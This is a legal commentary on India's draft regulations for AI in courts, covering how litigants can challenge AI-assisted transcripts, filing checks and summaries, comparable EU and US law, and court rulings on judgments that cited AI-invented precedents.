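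For routine administrative tools, a general notice on the court's website and summonses should be enough. Brazil's on-screen list of models is a good example. A report to the United Nations General Assembly, A/80/169, similarly recommends publishing key information about court AI systems. Regulation 45 of the Indian draft would also require each High Court, tribunal and commission to publish an annual report summarising its AI systems, audits and incidents. Parties can't learn from these general disclosures what happened in their own case, so the court should still notify them individually whenever an AI output becomes part of the evidence or affects when a person in custody gets a hearing.

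Many of the people who most need these notices have no lawyer, and some can't read. The Indian draft's "accessible manner" requirement should mean at least that the notice is in the party's own language and that a court officer explains it aloud to anyone who needs it. Before testimony begins, the judge could take a few seconds to tell the witness that software will write down the answers and that the witness can correct the text when the court reads it back.

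## Challenging an AI-assisted step while the case is pending

A party who finds a mistake in an AI-assisted step before judgment can usually get it fixed easily, because the witness is still available and the judge hasn't committed to a result. Correcting one line of a transcript may take fifteen minutes, while the same error discovered on appeal may mean a new trial. The Supreme Court of India's draft expressly lets parties complain, but only about uses of AI that regulation 20 forbids. Most mistakes will probably come from tools that regulation 19 permits, such as transcription and translation software.

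### Making the objection

The draft has no procedure for objecting to a permitted tool, so a party has to rely on the draft's other provisions and ordinary court practice. A party that has received no notice can start by asking in writing whether the court used AI and, if so, which tool it used, for what, and who checked the result. The draft gives no right to an answer, but a judge has little reason to refuse if one sentence would be enough.

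The party then needs the use record, the source material and the unedited output. For a translated statement, this means the original, the software's version and the corrected version. The court shouldn't demand proof of an error before releasing these documents, because the party needs them to find any error.

The objection should identify a specific error. If a party says that page 14 of the transcript should read "I did not see the notice" instead of "I saw the notice", a clerk with the recording can settle the question in minutes. A general complaint that the software makes mistakes gives the court nothing to check. The party should also explain why the line matters, since no court should stop a trial over a trivial error such as a misspelt street name.

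If the objection is plausible, a person should redo the step from the source without looking at the AI output first. Ideally, this person is not the officer who certified the output, because that officer has a reason to find it correct. The reviewer should then write two or three sentences on what they compared, what they found and what they changed.

Mishra and colleagues propose telling litigants more: that the judge consulted AI, what kind of output it produced, and whether the judge followed it. But they would not require judges to give reasons just for departing from an AI recommendation, because a judgment has to stand on its own reasoning. This exception is sensible, because requiring those reasons would always make following the software less work than departing from it.

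While it considers the challenge, the court should pause only the parts of the case that depend on the disputed step, because pausing everything would reward a party who wants delay. If the dispute is about one witness's answer, the court can hear the other witnesses but should postpone final arguments on that issue. When someone is in custody, even a short pause can do harm, so it is better to redo the step the same day.

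### A transcript that drops a "not"

In Kerala, the parties can open a signed deposition in the case management system, so a lawyer could read it that evening and find that a "not" is missing. The witness may already have caught the error if the court read the evidence back. But when a witness disputes the text, Indian criminal procedure allows the judge to attach a memorandum of the objection, with any necessary remarks, instead of correcting it. The file then contains two versions of the answer.

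Bulgarian courts have a more definite procedure for disputed transcripts of covert police recordings. According to *The Use of Data from Information Systems in Court Proceedings* (Bankova and Dimitrov, 2026), when the accused contests a transcript, the court must obtain the original audio, let the parties listen to it, and compare it with the transcript. If they differ, the court appoints an expert in recorded speech. An inaccuracy may count as a procedural violation and lead the court to exclude the evidence.

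An Indian court could adopt the first three steps for ordinary depositions and would rarely need the expert. Excluding the evidence would usually be a mistake, because the witness did nothing wrong and a corrected transcript solves the problem. If no recording exists, the judge can recall the witness under either civil or criminal procedure. This is a much weaker remedy, because a witness who returns two months later, and by then knows how much depends on the answer, may give a different one.

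### A valid filing that software marks as defective

*Justice, Algorithm and Missing Remedies* (Jhunjhunwala and Maheswari, 2026) gives the example of an urgent bail application that software wrongly marks as incomplete. Nobody has refused bail, but the application doesn't reach a judge. The draft classes checking filings for defects as administrative work, which makes the error easy to overlook.

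The danger comes from the exemption in regulation 8(3) for certified administrative tools. Jhunjhunwala and Maheswari attribute it to regulation 19, which they read as allowing case management and legal research tools to run without mandatory human oversight. That reading isn't quite right, because the opening words of regulation 19 subject every listed use to supervision and verification.

The applicant needs to know which defect the software found, on which page, and under which filing rule. The message "Application incomplete" doesn't help an applicant who believes everything is there. A registry officer should then look at the filing and either accept it or confirm the defect. Regulation 40 already lets the officer overrule the software. If the officer confirms the defect and the applicant still disagrees, a judge should decide the matter, and in bail cases should do so the same day.

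The court should also treat a wrongly rejected filing as filed on the day the party first submitted it. Otherwise a party could miss a legal deadline because of the court's software.

LiveLaw reported that the Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association would restrict AI even in administrative work that materially influences the outcome of a case. The association gave defect checks and urgent listings as examples of work that can affect rights. For defect checks, a quick route to a human officer seems better than a ban on the software, because human clerks also reject valid filings and a ban would not help those applicants.

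### An interim order that overlooks a defence

An AI summary is harder to challenge when the party only suspects that the judge used one. For example, a court temporarily stops a builder's work at a neighbour's request. The builder had argued that she held a permit and that the neighbour had waited two years to complain. The order addresses the permit but not the delay, and the builder suspects that the judge read an AI summary that left out the delay.

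The defendant's best objection is that the order does not deal with her second defence. This is true whether an AI tool, a clerk or the judge missed the point, and she can prove it with two documents she already has. She can also ask whether the court used AI to summarise the pleadings. The judge could respond by reading the defence itself and ruling on the delay, which would redo the step without disclosing any private notes.

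The Code of Civil Procedure lets a dissatisfied party apply to the same court to discharge or vary a temporary injunction. This works fairly well if the judge made the order without hearing the builder. If the judge heard her first, the court can change the order on her application only if circumstances have changed or the order causes undue hardship. An overlooked argument may not meet either condition, so she may have to appeal against the interim order while the main case continues. The final version of the regulations could avoid this by letting a judge reopen an interim order whenever an AI output omitted or misstated something material.

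### What regulation 52 covers

Under Regulation 52(1), a party to a proceeding who is harmed, directly or indirectly, by a prohibited use of AI may apply "at the earliest opportunity" to the court that used the system. The court must give a reasonable opportunity to be heard and then make whatever orders it considers appropriate. These could presumably include discarding an output, having a person redo the step, or pausing the case. The regulation sets no deadline for the decision and gives the applicant no right to see the use record.

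Its main defect is that it covers only prohibited uses. In *Commitments Without Architecture*, Shekhar and Shyam (2026) give the examples of an approved translation tool that mistranslates pleadings in a minority language and an approved transcription tool that consistently mishears certain accents. Either error could change the result of a case, but neither falls within regulation 20. Shekhar and Shyam argue that this gap conflicts with the constitutional guarantees of equality and fair procedure, because the right to be heard includes a right to be heard accurately. Their description of the right is convincing, but whether the draft violates it depends on how well the remedies outside regulation 52 work.

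The three examples would come out roughly like this:

| Problem | Could regulation 52 apply? | Other remedies before judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript drops a "not" | Probably not, if the court disclosed the tool | Correct the text from the recording, or recall the witness |
| Software rejects a valid bail application | Probably not, if the court disclosed the tool | Ask a registry officer to accept it, then a judge |
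| An interim order overlooks a defence | Possibly, if the judge relied solely on an AI summary or didn't disclose it | Apply to vary the order, or appeal against it |

Regulation 52 probably doesn't cover ordinary errors, but clause (e) of regulation 20, which bans undisclosed, opaque or unexplainable systems, makes this uncertain. A party with a bad transcript could argue that the tool was unlawful because nobody can explain how a neural network recognises speech. If the court agreed, the party could use regulation 52, but the same ruling would outlaw the tool in every other trial. A dispute about one missing word would become a dispute about whether courts may use modern speech recognition. Extending regulation 52 to ordinary errors would remove the reason to make this argument.

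The phrase "at the earliest opportunity" could also defeat good claims, because a party who never received notice may not learn of the tool until months later. The requirement usefully encourages parties to object while the court can still correct the step, but the time should run from when the party could reasonably have discovered the problem.

Two less prominent provisions apply more broadly than regulation 52(1). One of them, regulation 52(2), lets a High Court set principles and procedures for grievances "arising from the use of AI in Court processes", with formats that people of limited legal literacy can use. Unlike regulation 52(1), this wording is not limited to prohibited uses, which favours a wider reading, although the clause could be read as only supplying forms for claims under regulation 52(1). A High Court could therefore probably create a procedure for faulty transcripts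 without waiting for the Supreme Court to amend the text.

Under Regulation 23(g), the Apex Body hears grievances about the use of AI, including permitted tools, but it can only recommend action, and the draft doesn't explain how a litigant would reach it. A single national body might notice that the same tool keeps failing in several states, but it is unlikely to help a litigant whose next hearing is days away.

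### What regulation 53 leaves in place

Regulation 53 preserves the remedies that other laws provide for harm caused by AI in court processes, but creates no new ones. It covers "any person", so a witness whom the software misquoted could rely on it, whereas regulation 52 is only for parties.

Data protection law adds little to a party's means of challenge. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act gives people a right of access to information about their data, but it has no rule on automated decisions and no right to an explanation, as Jhunjhunwala and Maheswari point out. They think the Act could still help when a listing tool misuses personal data, but this is doubtful because, under section 17, the rights of access and correction and most of the Act's duties do not apply to processing that a court needs for its judicial functions.

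The other main remedy is supervision by the High Court. The National Law University, Jodhpur reads regulation 53 as preserving applications to the Supreme Court and High Courts under Articles 32 and 226 of the Constitution. Those articles let the courts issue writs (orders that require or forbid official action). A party could use Article 226 against a registry that refuses to accept a valid filing. But in *Radhey Shyam v. Chhabi Nath* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a civil court's judicial orders can't be challenged by writ under that article. A party who objects to a trial judge's ruling on a transcript would have to ask the High Court to use its power of superintendence under Article 227. The High Court uses that power sparingly and not as a substitute for an appeal on the facts.

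Shekhar and Shyam argue that High Court proceedings take more time and money than most affected litigants can spare. They are clearly right about disputes over a single sentence. But the High Courts' supervisory power under Article 227 also allows them to make general rules for the courts below them, and a single order requiring those courts to keep all audio until a case ends would help more people than hundreds of separate petitions.

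### Proposed changes to regulation 52

Shekhar and Shyam would let any party harmed by an AI system in a proceeding apply for relief, whether or not regulation 20 prohibits the use. The National Law University, Jodhpur would instead allow relief only for harm caused by a violation of any of the regulations. For example, if a careful translator misses an error, nobody has violated a rule, so the university's version would give the harmed party no relief. Shekhar and Shyam's wording is better because it makes relief depend on harm rather than fault.

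Both proposals would add a way to report errors outside the case. Shekhar and Shyam want a grievance officer in each High Court's AI Secretariat to record complaints and escalate repeated failures. The university proposes an online portal with deadlines and published, anonymised statistics. These would help fill the gap in regulation 39, which relies on court officers to report the tool's errors. But parties would still have to ask the judge to correct the deposition, because recording a complaint doesn't change it.

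Jhunjhunwala and Maheswari propose that the court explain the administrative decision to an affected party within a fixed period, giving the tool's purpose, its inputs and the reasons for the decision. A party who showed an adverse effect could then go to a panel of judicial officers and technical experts. The panel would suit a claim that a listing tool systematically disadvantages one group, but it would be far too slow for the rejected bail application, where an officer needs only ten minutes to review the file.

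### European rights to explanation and human review

Several of these proposals borrow from Europe. Mrudula and Harikrishnan criticize the Indian draft for making explainability a principle rather than a right that litigants can enforce. The draft requires explanations only "where appropriate" and does not say who decides when that is. EU law does have enforceable rights, but they were not designed mainly for courts and apply to them only in part.

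Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people obtain their personal data from whoever processes it. If the processing includes certain automated decisions, they can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Contracts and explicit consent are exceptions, but the person can still demand human intervention, put forward their view and contest the decision. Decisions that a law authorises are also an exception, and that law must include suitable safeguards.

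Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but it can still apply when a human signs the decision. The EU Court of Justice considered its scope in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. A woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower would have had no effective protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have had to.

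In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the court settled in February 2025 what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. According to Jhunjhunwala and Maheswari, the court required an intelligible account of "the procedures and principles actually applied" to the customer's data. Showing how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

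If software rejects a bail application, a good explanation would tell the applicant what would have changed the result. For example, "The software would have accepted this filing if page 7 had a signature" lets the applicant check page 7. If a transcript is faulty, an explanation of the speech model would be of little use compared with the recording.

*SCHUFA* could also matter for a registry whose officers confirm every defect that the software flags. By analogy, the flag is the real decision. However, the case concerned a score that one company supplied to another, and it isn't certain that the reasoning extends to a clerk and a tool in the same court. Applying it to a judge who reads an AI summary along with other material would be a stretch, because a summary doesn't recommend a result in the way a credit score does.

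The GDPR applies to courts, but with major limits. Member states may restrict both rights to protect judicial independence and proceedings. Data protection regulators may not supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, and a separate directive governs much of the data processing in criminal cases. Only individuals, not companies, have these rights.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act fits the courtroom better than Article 22 of the GDPR because it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. When a deployer bases a decision on the output of one of these systems, a person can demand an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.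 But Article 86 gives only a right to an explanation, not a right to have a person redo the step.

Article 86 is narrower than Jhunjhunwala and Maheswari suggest when they treat it as covering administrative court systems in general. Ordinary transcription software and a tool that checks filings for signatures would probably fall outside the high-risk class. Of the three examples, only the summary behind the builder's interim order has a good chance of qualifying as high-risk.

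Article 86's starting date is also unclear. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay to December 2027 as applying to sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it may have applied since August 2026, but it depends on a classification in the delayed sections. A litigant who relied on it today would probably have to argue about whether it applies yet before getting any explanation.

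### *State v. Loomis*

The leading American case concerns how much of a tool a party can inspect. In 2013, prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with offences connected to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to lesser charges of attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated his risk of reoffending as high. The judge referred to the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

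Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process. He couldn't test their accuracy because the developer, Northpointe, treated the method as a trade secret. He also objected that the tool scored him using group statistics and took account of his sex.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in 2016. On accuracy, it reasoned that the score came from public records and Loomis's own answers to a questionnaire, so he could check those inputs and dispute mistakes. The trial judge hadn't seen how the score was calculated either. The court treated sex as a factor that made the forecast more accurate, and considered the sentence individual enough because the judge had other reasons for it.

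It did set limits. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that support the sentence. Any report containing COMPAS scores must also warn that:

- the developer hasn't disclosed how the tool weighs its factors;
- the scores rely on group data and can't identify a particular high-risk individual;
- nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
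- some studies question whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- its users must keep monitoring and adjusting it as populations change.

Disputing the inputs is useful but limited. A defendant can show that the report lists five arrests when there were three, but without the weights, nobody can tell him whether the correction moves him from high risk to medium, or whether the tool should have counted arrests so heavily. The warnings don't solve this, because a judge who reads that a score may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders still doesn't know whether it does so for this defendant, or by how much. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem.

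Shekhar and Shyam use *Loomis* to defend India's ban on risk scores, saying the defendant could not verify or meaningfully challenge his score. This is slightly overstated, because he had access to the inputs, but the ban does avoid the problem. Permitted tools could still raise it. A litigant who suspects that a listing tool always puts certain cases last can check the data about her own case and still learn nothing about how the tool ranks it.

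The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, and no later ruling appears to have displaced the Wisconsin decision. Some other states give defendants more access to their risk assessments. In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals held that a judge violated due process by refusing to show a defendant more than a summary of his assessment. A 2019 Idaho law opens the records behind pretrial risk tools to public inspection and lets defendants review the calculations behind their own scores. It also stops developers from withholding information in a criminal case by claiming it is a trade secret.

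In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court gave the defence access to the source code of a DNA analysis program, under an order that protected the developer's secrets. The same court ordered prosecutors in *State v. Arteaga* (2023) to disclose details of a facial recognition search, including the system's error rates. These rulings weaken the claim that a court must choose between keeping a trade secret and letting the defence test the tool. They don't overturn *Loomis*, because they concern evidence of guilt and not sentencing.

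### Who should have to prove the error

Normally the person who alleges a mistake has to prove it, which is difficult when the court holds the log, the recording and the unedited output. Indian evidence law also lets a court presume that officials performed their acts regularly, so it may presume that a signed certificate was properly prepared even if the officer spent two minutes on it. Mishra and colleagues add that regulation 16 creates a presumption in favour of adopting AI, which shifts the burden of showing harm onto the people affected.

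Under a fairer rule, the party would first identify a specific error that could matter and give some reason to think it occurred, such as the witness's own recollection. The court would then have to produce the source and the use record. If it couldn't show that somebody had checked the disputed passage, a person would have to redo the step.

The threshold can be low because redoing a step takes little time. If checking a passage takes 15 minutes and only one objection in five is right, the court spends 75 minutes for each error it corrects, far less than a retrial would take. A party who wants more than a correction, such as the exclusion of a witness's evidence or the suspension of an injunction, should have to show that the error probably affected that evidence or injunction.

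If a court loses the recording of a witness's testimony, it should treat the transcript as unverified and recall the witness if possible. Indian courts may presume that evidence a person withholds would have hurt that person's case. Applying this presumption here would usually be unfair, because it would penalize the opposing party for the court's loss of the recording.

Most objections won't require access to the tool's method. To prove that the software dropped a "not", a party needs the audio but not the source code. The method, or at least the tool's behaviour over many cases, matters when the complaint is about a pattern. A party who alleges that a transcription tool mistranscribes speakers of one dialect could ask for the latest audit and for a test on sample recordings. If those did not settle the question, an expert could inspect the system under a confidentiality order like the one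 in *Pickett*. The expert would probably have to work inside the court building, because regulation 38(2) limits outside audits.

### Whether judges can rule on their own use of AI

Under Regulation 52, the complaint goes to the court that used the tool. The National Law University, Jodhpur, calls this a structural conflict of interest and proposes that complaints go to a designated higher court instead. It also objects that the draft provides no appeal from an unsatisfactory order.

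The conflict is real in some cases but slight in others. Judges routinely correct their own small errors, and a trial judge who compares a transcript with the recording is mainly checking the work of software and a court officer. The judge also knows the case and can act the same day. Sending every such dispute to a higher court would delay a short task by several months.

A claim that the judge relied on an AI summary instead of reading the file is different, because the dispute is then about what the judge did, and the judge is the main witness. Regulation 5(2) keeps the Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct in force, and these call for judges to step aside if they have personal knowledge of disputed evidentiary facts. It is arguable whether the use of a chatbot counts as such a fact, but the reason for the rule applies here.

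In most of these cases, the judge could still make the argument unnecessary by reading the overlooked defence and ruling on it. If the party disputes the judge's account of how they used AI, another judge should examine the log and the output under seal. The second judge could come from the same district if it has more than one judge, and a higher court would need to get involved only if the ruling left the party dissatisfied.

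Under the university's proposal, a party unhappy with a District Court's order would appeal to the High Court's AI Committee. That committee approved the tool and has a stake in the tool's reputation. It also does administrative work, so it is an odd body to review a judicial order. An ordinary bench of the High Court would be more independent.

### Parties without a lawyer

An unrepresented tenant is unlikely to know that regulation 20 differs from regulation 19, or that a writ may not be available against a civil court's order, but she may well know that her neighbour said "I did not see the notice". A usable procedure would let her say so in court and have a court officer write down the objection, find the passage and play the recording.

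Half a page would be enough for a written complaint saying which document is wrong, where, and what it should say. The party shouldn't have to name the tool or the regulation, or show that AI caused the error, because a mistake in a transcript needs the same correction whether software or a typist made it. The secretariat can work out the cause afterwards.

The draft requires training for judges, advocates and court staff but leaves out litigants. The National Law University, Jodhpur proposes adding plain-language guides in several languages and information about legal aid. Free legal aid in India already covers women, people in custody, members of disadvantaged castes and tribes, and people on low incomes, among others. Legal aid lawyers would need the same access to recordings and records of AI use as any other lawyer, preferably without a formal application each time.

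Regulation 19(1)(f) permits chatbots that help litigants use court services. A chatbot could help someone fill in the form, but it should not be the only way to complain. Speech software that mistranscribes a witness's dialect may do so again when the witness dictates an objection, so every court needs a staffed counter. Prisoners can't reach a counter, so the registry should send their defect notices to the jail and the legal aid office on the same day.

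## Appeals, recall of orders and discipline after judgment

Once a judge has signed a judgment, correcting an AI error means reopening a decision that the winning side may already rely on. Indian courts applied two very different tests in 2026. In January, the Andhra Pradesh High Court upheld an order that cited four invented judgments because it still considered the order legally correct. In July, the Supreme Court held that courts must set aside a decision containing even "an iota" of invented material. The Supreme Court's rule now prevails, but it is probably too strict.

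### An order that was right despite its citations

*Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* began in 2019 as a suit over land in Vijayawada. The trial court appointed an advocate commissioner, a lawyer who inspects property and reports to the court, to check whether the disputed land lay within a plot that the first defendant had bought in 1989. The defendants asked the court to strike out the commissioner's report. They alleged that the commissioner had colluded with the plaintiffs and had not used an official surveyor, despite the High Court's direction to do so.

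The trial judge refused on 19 August 2025, reasoning that the report was evidence like any other and the defendants could attack it at trial. She cited four judgments in support, including one with a citation dated 1071. The defendants complained to the High Court that none of the four existed, and the High Court asked the judge to explain. *Civil Revision Petition No. 2487 of 2025*, the High Court's order of 21 January 2026 by Tilhari, records her reply that she had used an AI tool for the first time and had believed its references were genuine. When she searched for the judgments later, she couldn't find them.

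Justice Tilhari accepted her explanation and dismissed the defendants' petition. Under his test, an invented citation doesn't invalidate an order if the judge stated and applied the law correctly. If the stated principle isn't the law, or the judge misapplied it because of the AI tool, a higher court should set the order aside. He found genuine Supreme Court rulings that supported the trial judge, since a commissioner's report doesn't bind the court and the parties can contest it. The defendants also hadn't lost anything yet, because they could still cross-examine the commissioner.

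This is close to the ordinary Indian rule. Under section 99 of the Code of Civil Procedure, an appeal court may not reverse a decree for an error that affects neither the merits nor the court's jurisdiction. The section didn't directly govern Tilhari's case, which was a supervisory petition and not an appeal, but the idea is the same.

Justices P.S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe of the Supreme Court of India took a much harsher view in *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026), an interim order of 27 February. They declared that a decision based on fake judgments is "not an error in the decision making" but misconduct. They called on the government's two senior law officers and the Bar Council of India to respond, and appointed a senior advocate, Shyam Divan, to assist the court. They also barred the trial court from proceeding on the basis of the commissioner's report.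 This protects the defendants for now but will probably delay a suit that is already seven years old.

Shrivastava (2026), in *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments*, reports that at a hearing on 5 May the judges asked the Bar Council to set up an expert committee, made no formal order and adjourned the case until 26 May. Shrivastava says a litigant cited the fake judgments, which conflicts with the trial judge's account. The judges at the hearing seemed aware that the trial judge's research was the problem. Yadav, in *After trial judge cites AI-generated judgment, Supreme Court asks BCI*, quotes them asking where responsibility lies when a judge's own research produces a non-existent case. No outlet appears to have reported a later hearing or a final ruling by early December, so the interim order is presumably still in force.

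### The "iota" rule

The same two judges answered part of that question on 2 July in the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026). The guarantor was Essel Infraprojects. The first tribunal's insolvency order of 28 August 2024 imposed a moratorium and appointed an interim resolution professional to run the company. Pooja Ramesh Singh, a suspended director, appealed, arguing that a corporate restructuring had moved the liability to another company and that the bank's renewed loan letter of 2017 no longer mentioned the guarantee.

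The appeal tribunal rejected her appeal on 11 September 2025. It repeated the fake authorities but also had a real basis for its decision in clause 8 of the guarantee deed, which provided that the guarantee would survive an amalgamation. Under Tilhari's test, the Supreme Court would have had to decide whether that clause was enough. The clause may well have been enough, but the director could have argued that it doesn't mention a demerger.

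Narasimha and Aradhe didn't reach that point. They held that a decision relying on fake precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether the fakes affected the result directly or indirectly. They set aside both orders without expressing an opinion on the merits, and sent the bank's application back to the first tribunal to decide, preferably within two weeks. The parties had to maintain the status quo in the meantime, but the judges didn't specify whether that kept the resolution professional in charge.

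The ruling doesn't mention *Gummadi*, but it binds the High Courts, so Tilhari's test is very unlikely to survive. If the judges apply their rule in *Gummadi*, they will set aside the August 2025 order and the trial court will have to consider the objections again, though the defendants could easily lose a second time.

The rule covers only fake material that someone presents or relies on as a precedent. If software mistranslates a witness or an AI summary leaves out a defence, the ordinary rules apply and the party has to show that the error affected the outcome. Oddly, this means that one fake citation on an undisputed point undoes the whole judgment, while a missing "not" in the main witness's evidence does so only if the party can show that effect.

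The phrase "no decision" could also cause trouble. In *Kiran Singh v. Chaman Paswan* (1954), the Supreme Court held that a party can attack a void decree whenever the other side tries to enforce it. If that rule applied to judgments that rely on fake citations, a debtor could find one in a ten-year-old judgment and refuse to pay. Narasimha and Aradhe probably didn't intend this, because they also wrote that such a decision "has to be set aside", which implies that it binds the parties until a court does so.

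On 2 September, another Supreme Court bench relied on the ruling. A customs officer in Surat had imposed a penalty of about ₹4.25 billion on a diamond trader, Vijay Gadiya, for allegedly declaring natural diamonds as lab-grown, and the Gujarat High Court had upheld it. SCC Online's *Supreme Court sets aside ₹425.27-crore Customs penalty order* (2026) reports that the court saw no need to examine the merits. The judges checked the officer's authorities and found that some didn't exist and others didn't support the propositions he drew from them. They set the penalty aside and ordered a fresh decision by a different officer of the same rank. Yadav, in *Supreme Court scraps ₹425 crore penalty over fake citations*, quotes their conclusion that the use of AI in the case "proves fatal" to the order.

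The misdescribed cases in *Gadiya* could greatly widen the rule. Judges and lawyers misread real cases long before chatbots existed, and appeal courts treated this as an ordinary error. If a misread case is now enough to overturn a decision only when AI caused the misreading, appeal courts will have to find out which tool the judge used, but if the cause doesn't matter, many ordinary judgments are at risk. The court didn't have to decide whether the cause matters, because the officer had also cited cases that didn't exist.

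### When a court recalls its own order

A court that discovers its own mistake can act much faster than an appeal court. On 30 December 2024, the Bengaluru bench of the Income Tax Appellate Tribunal ruled against Buckeye Trust in a dispute over assets worth about ₹6.7 billion that the founder had transferred to the trust. The tribunal relied on four supposed judgments. Dhankar (2025), in *Phantom Precedents*, found that two were entirely fabricated, one had an invented name attached to another case's citation, and the fourth led to a case on an irrelevant point. Eight days after the ruling, on 7 January 2025, the tribunal recalled the whole order because of "inadvertent errors" and scheduled a new hearing.

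Dhankar argues that the recall was itself unlawful. The Income Tax Act lets the tribunal correct a mistake that is apparent from the record, and the Supreme Court held in *Commissioner of Income Tax v. Reliance Telecom* that this power doesn't extend to rehearing a case on the merits. This objection is serious, but if the tribunal had only deleted the four cases, the trust would have been left with an order whose reasoning was incomplete.

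*Pooja Ramesh Singh* may have strengthened the case for recall, since a tribunal can argue that recalling an order that was never a decision is not a rehearing, but the Supreme Court hasn't held this. In criminal cases, Indian procedure generally bars a court from altering a signed judgment except to correct a clerical or arithmetical error. A judge who discovers even a day later that a conviction cites an invented case would apparently have to leave the error to the appeal court. It would help everyone if courts had an express power to recall such a judgment within, say, 30 days, after hearing both sides.

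The trust then learned that the judicial member who had written the recalled order would rehear the case. According to Moneylife's *‘AI-driven’ Tribunal Order Sparks Bias Fears* (2025), the Karnataka High Court temporarily stopped the proceedings before that member on 19 August 2025, noting that the first order appeared to be "artificial intelligence driven". The tribunal's president moved the case to another bench, and the High Court closed the matter on 18 September.

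The new bench dismissed the trust's appeal on 12 February 2026. Dubey (2026) concluded in *Buckeye Trust v. PCIT-2* that the trust wasn't solely for the founder's relatives, because the deed let the trustee add other beneficiaries. TaxTMI lists a similar finding among the main holdings of the recalled order. After 13 months, the trust had lost again on much the same ground. It gained something from having its appeal decided by members who had no stake in defending the first decision, but the tax authorities had to wait just as long.

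### Tests in other countries

A woman in the US state of Georgia asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that it was improper to notify her only by publication. The court refused in an order that relied on non-existent cases. Watkins (2025), in *Shahid v. Esaam*, writing for the Court of Appeals of Georgia, vacated the order on 30 June 2025 and sent the case back for a new hearing. Freed (2025), in *Georgia Court Confronts Lawyer's Apparent Use of AI*, explains that the husband's lawyer had supplied the fake cases and that the trial court had put two of them into its order. The lawyer then cited more fake cases on appeal. Legal AI Governance's *Shahid v. Esaam* reports that 11 of 15 citations were fabricated and that the penalty was $2,500, the maximum available. Setting the order aside seems plainly fair, because the cost of a new hearing fell partly on the side whose lawyer had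 caused the problem.

In June 2025, Argentine judge Carlos Richeri sentenced a man to two years and six months in prison for a robbery in Esquel, Chubut province. His judgment still contained a phrase from a chatbot's reply offering him a section ready to copy and paste. The three appeal judges, Estefanía, Zacchino and Dal Verme, noticed the phrase. Perfil's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that they annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial before a different judge.

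The headnote in CIJur's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025) lists due process, human control, the duty to give reasons and the right to one's "natural judge", the judge appointed by law to decide the case. The chamber annulled the ruling because the judge seemed to have handed over part of his reasoning to AI, in a province whose rules allow AI only under a mandatory protocol. The annulment didn't depend on a fake precedent. The decision may not be final, because Poder Judicial del Chubut's *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja* concerns a further challenge in which a court reviewed the chamber's reasoning.

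Argentine courts are more lenient when a lawyer, rather than a judge, uses a chatbot. Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an appeal chamber in Morón considered a lawyer's appeal that still contained fragments of a chatbot exchange. The chamber held that AI use is not in itself a ground of nullity, and that the consequences depend on the substance of the grounds of appeal and on whether anyone suffered prejudice. The distinction makes sense because a lawyer, unlike a judge, doesn't owe the parties an independent decision.

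Colombia's Constitutional Court also examined the judge's own role but let the ruling stand. Pandit and Zaffar (2026) report in *Inside India's courts, AI's growing role sparks concern* that the judge in the 2023 autism case, which led to Colombia's disclosure rules, had included a transcript of his ChatGPT conversation and explained that the tool had assisted his reasoning, not replaced it. The Constitutional Court accepted this in decision T-323 of 2024, mainly because he had reached and reasoned his decision before he consulted the chatbot. Giammalva Bonfigli's *Copiar y pegar* compares this ruling with the Chubut annulment and notes that both courts relied on the natural-judge principle. The results probably differ because of timing and openness. The Colombian judge published his questions, while readers of Richeri's ruling learned about the chatbot by accident.

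Timing was also decisive in a later Colombian case. El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* reports that defence lawyers in Cali found a draft conviction in the digital case file before closing arguments. The draft included an 18-year sentence and an assessment of the evidence, and it showed signs of AI use. The Supreme Court upheld the defendant's rights to due process and an impartial trial. A draft written by a human clerk would have raised much the same problem, because its presence in the file before closing arguments suggested that the court had already decided.

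| Case | Invented authorities? | What the reviewing court considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gummadi*, High Court | Yes | Whether the order was right in law | Order stood; Supreme Court case apparently pending |
| *Pooja Ramesh Singh* | Yes | Whether any fake precedent entered the decision | Both orders set aside |
| *Buckeye Trust* | Yes | "Inadvertent errors" in its own order | Recalled; the trust lost again |
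| *Shahid v. Esaam* | Yes | Whether the order relied on non-existent cases | Vacated; new hearing |
| Chubut | Not the reason for annulment | Whether the judge had done the reasoning | Annulled; new trial ordered |
| T-323 of 2024 | Not the issue | Whether the chatbot had replaced the judge | Ruling stood |

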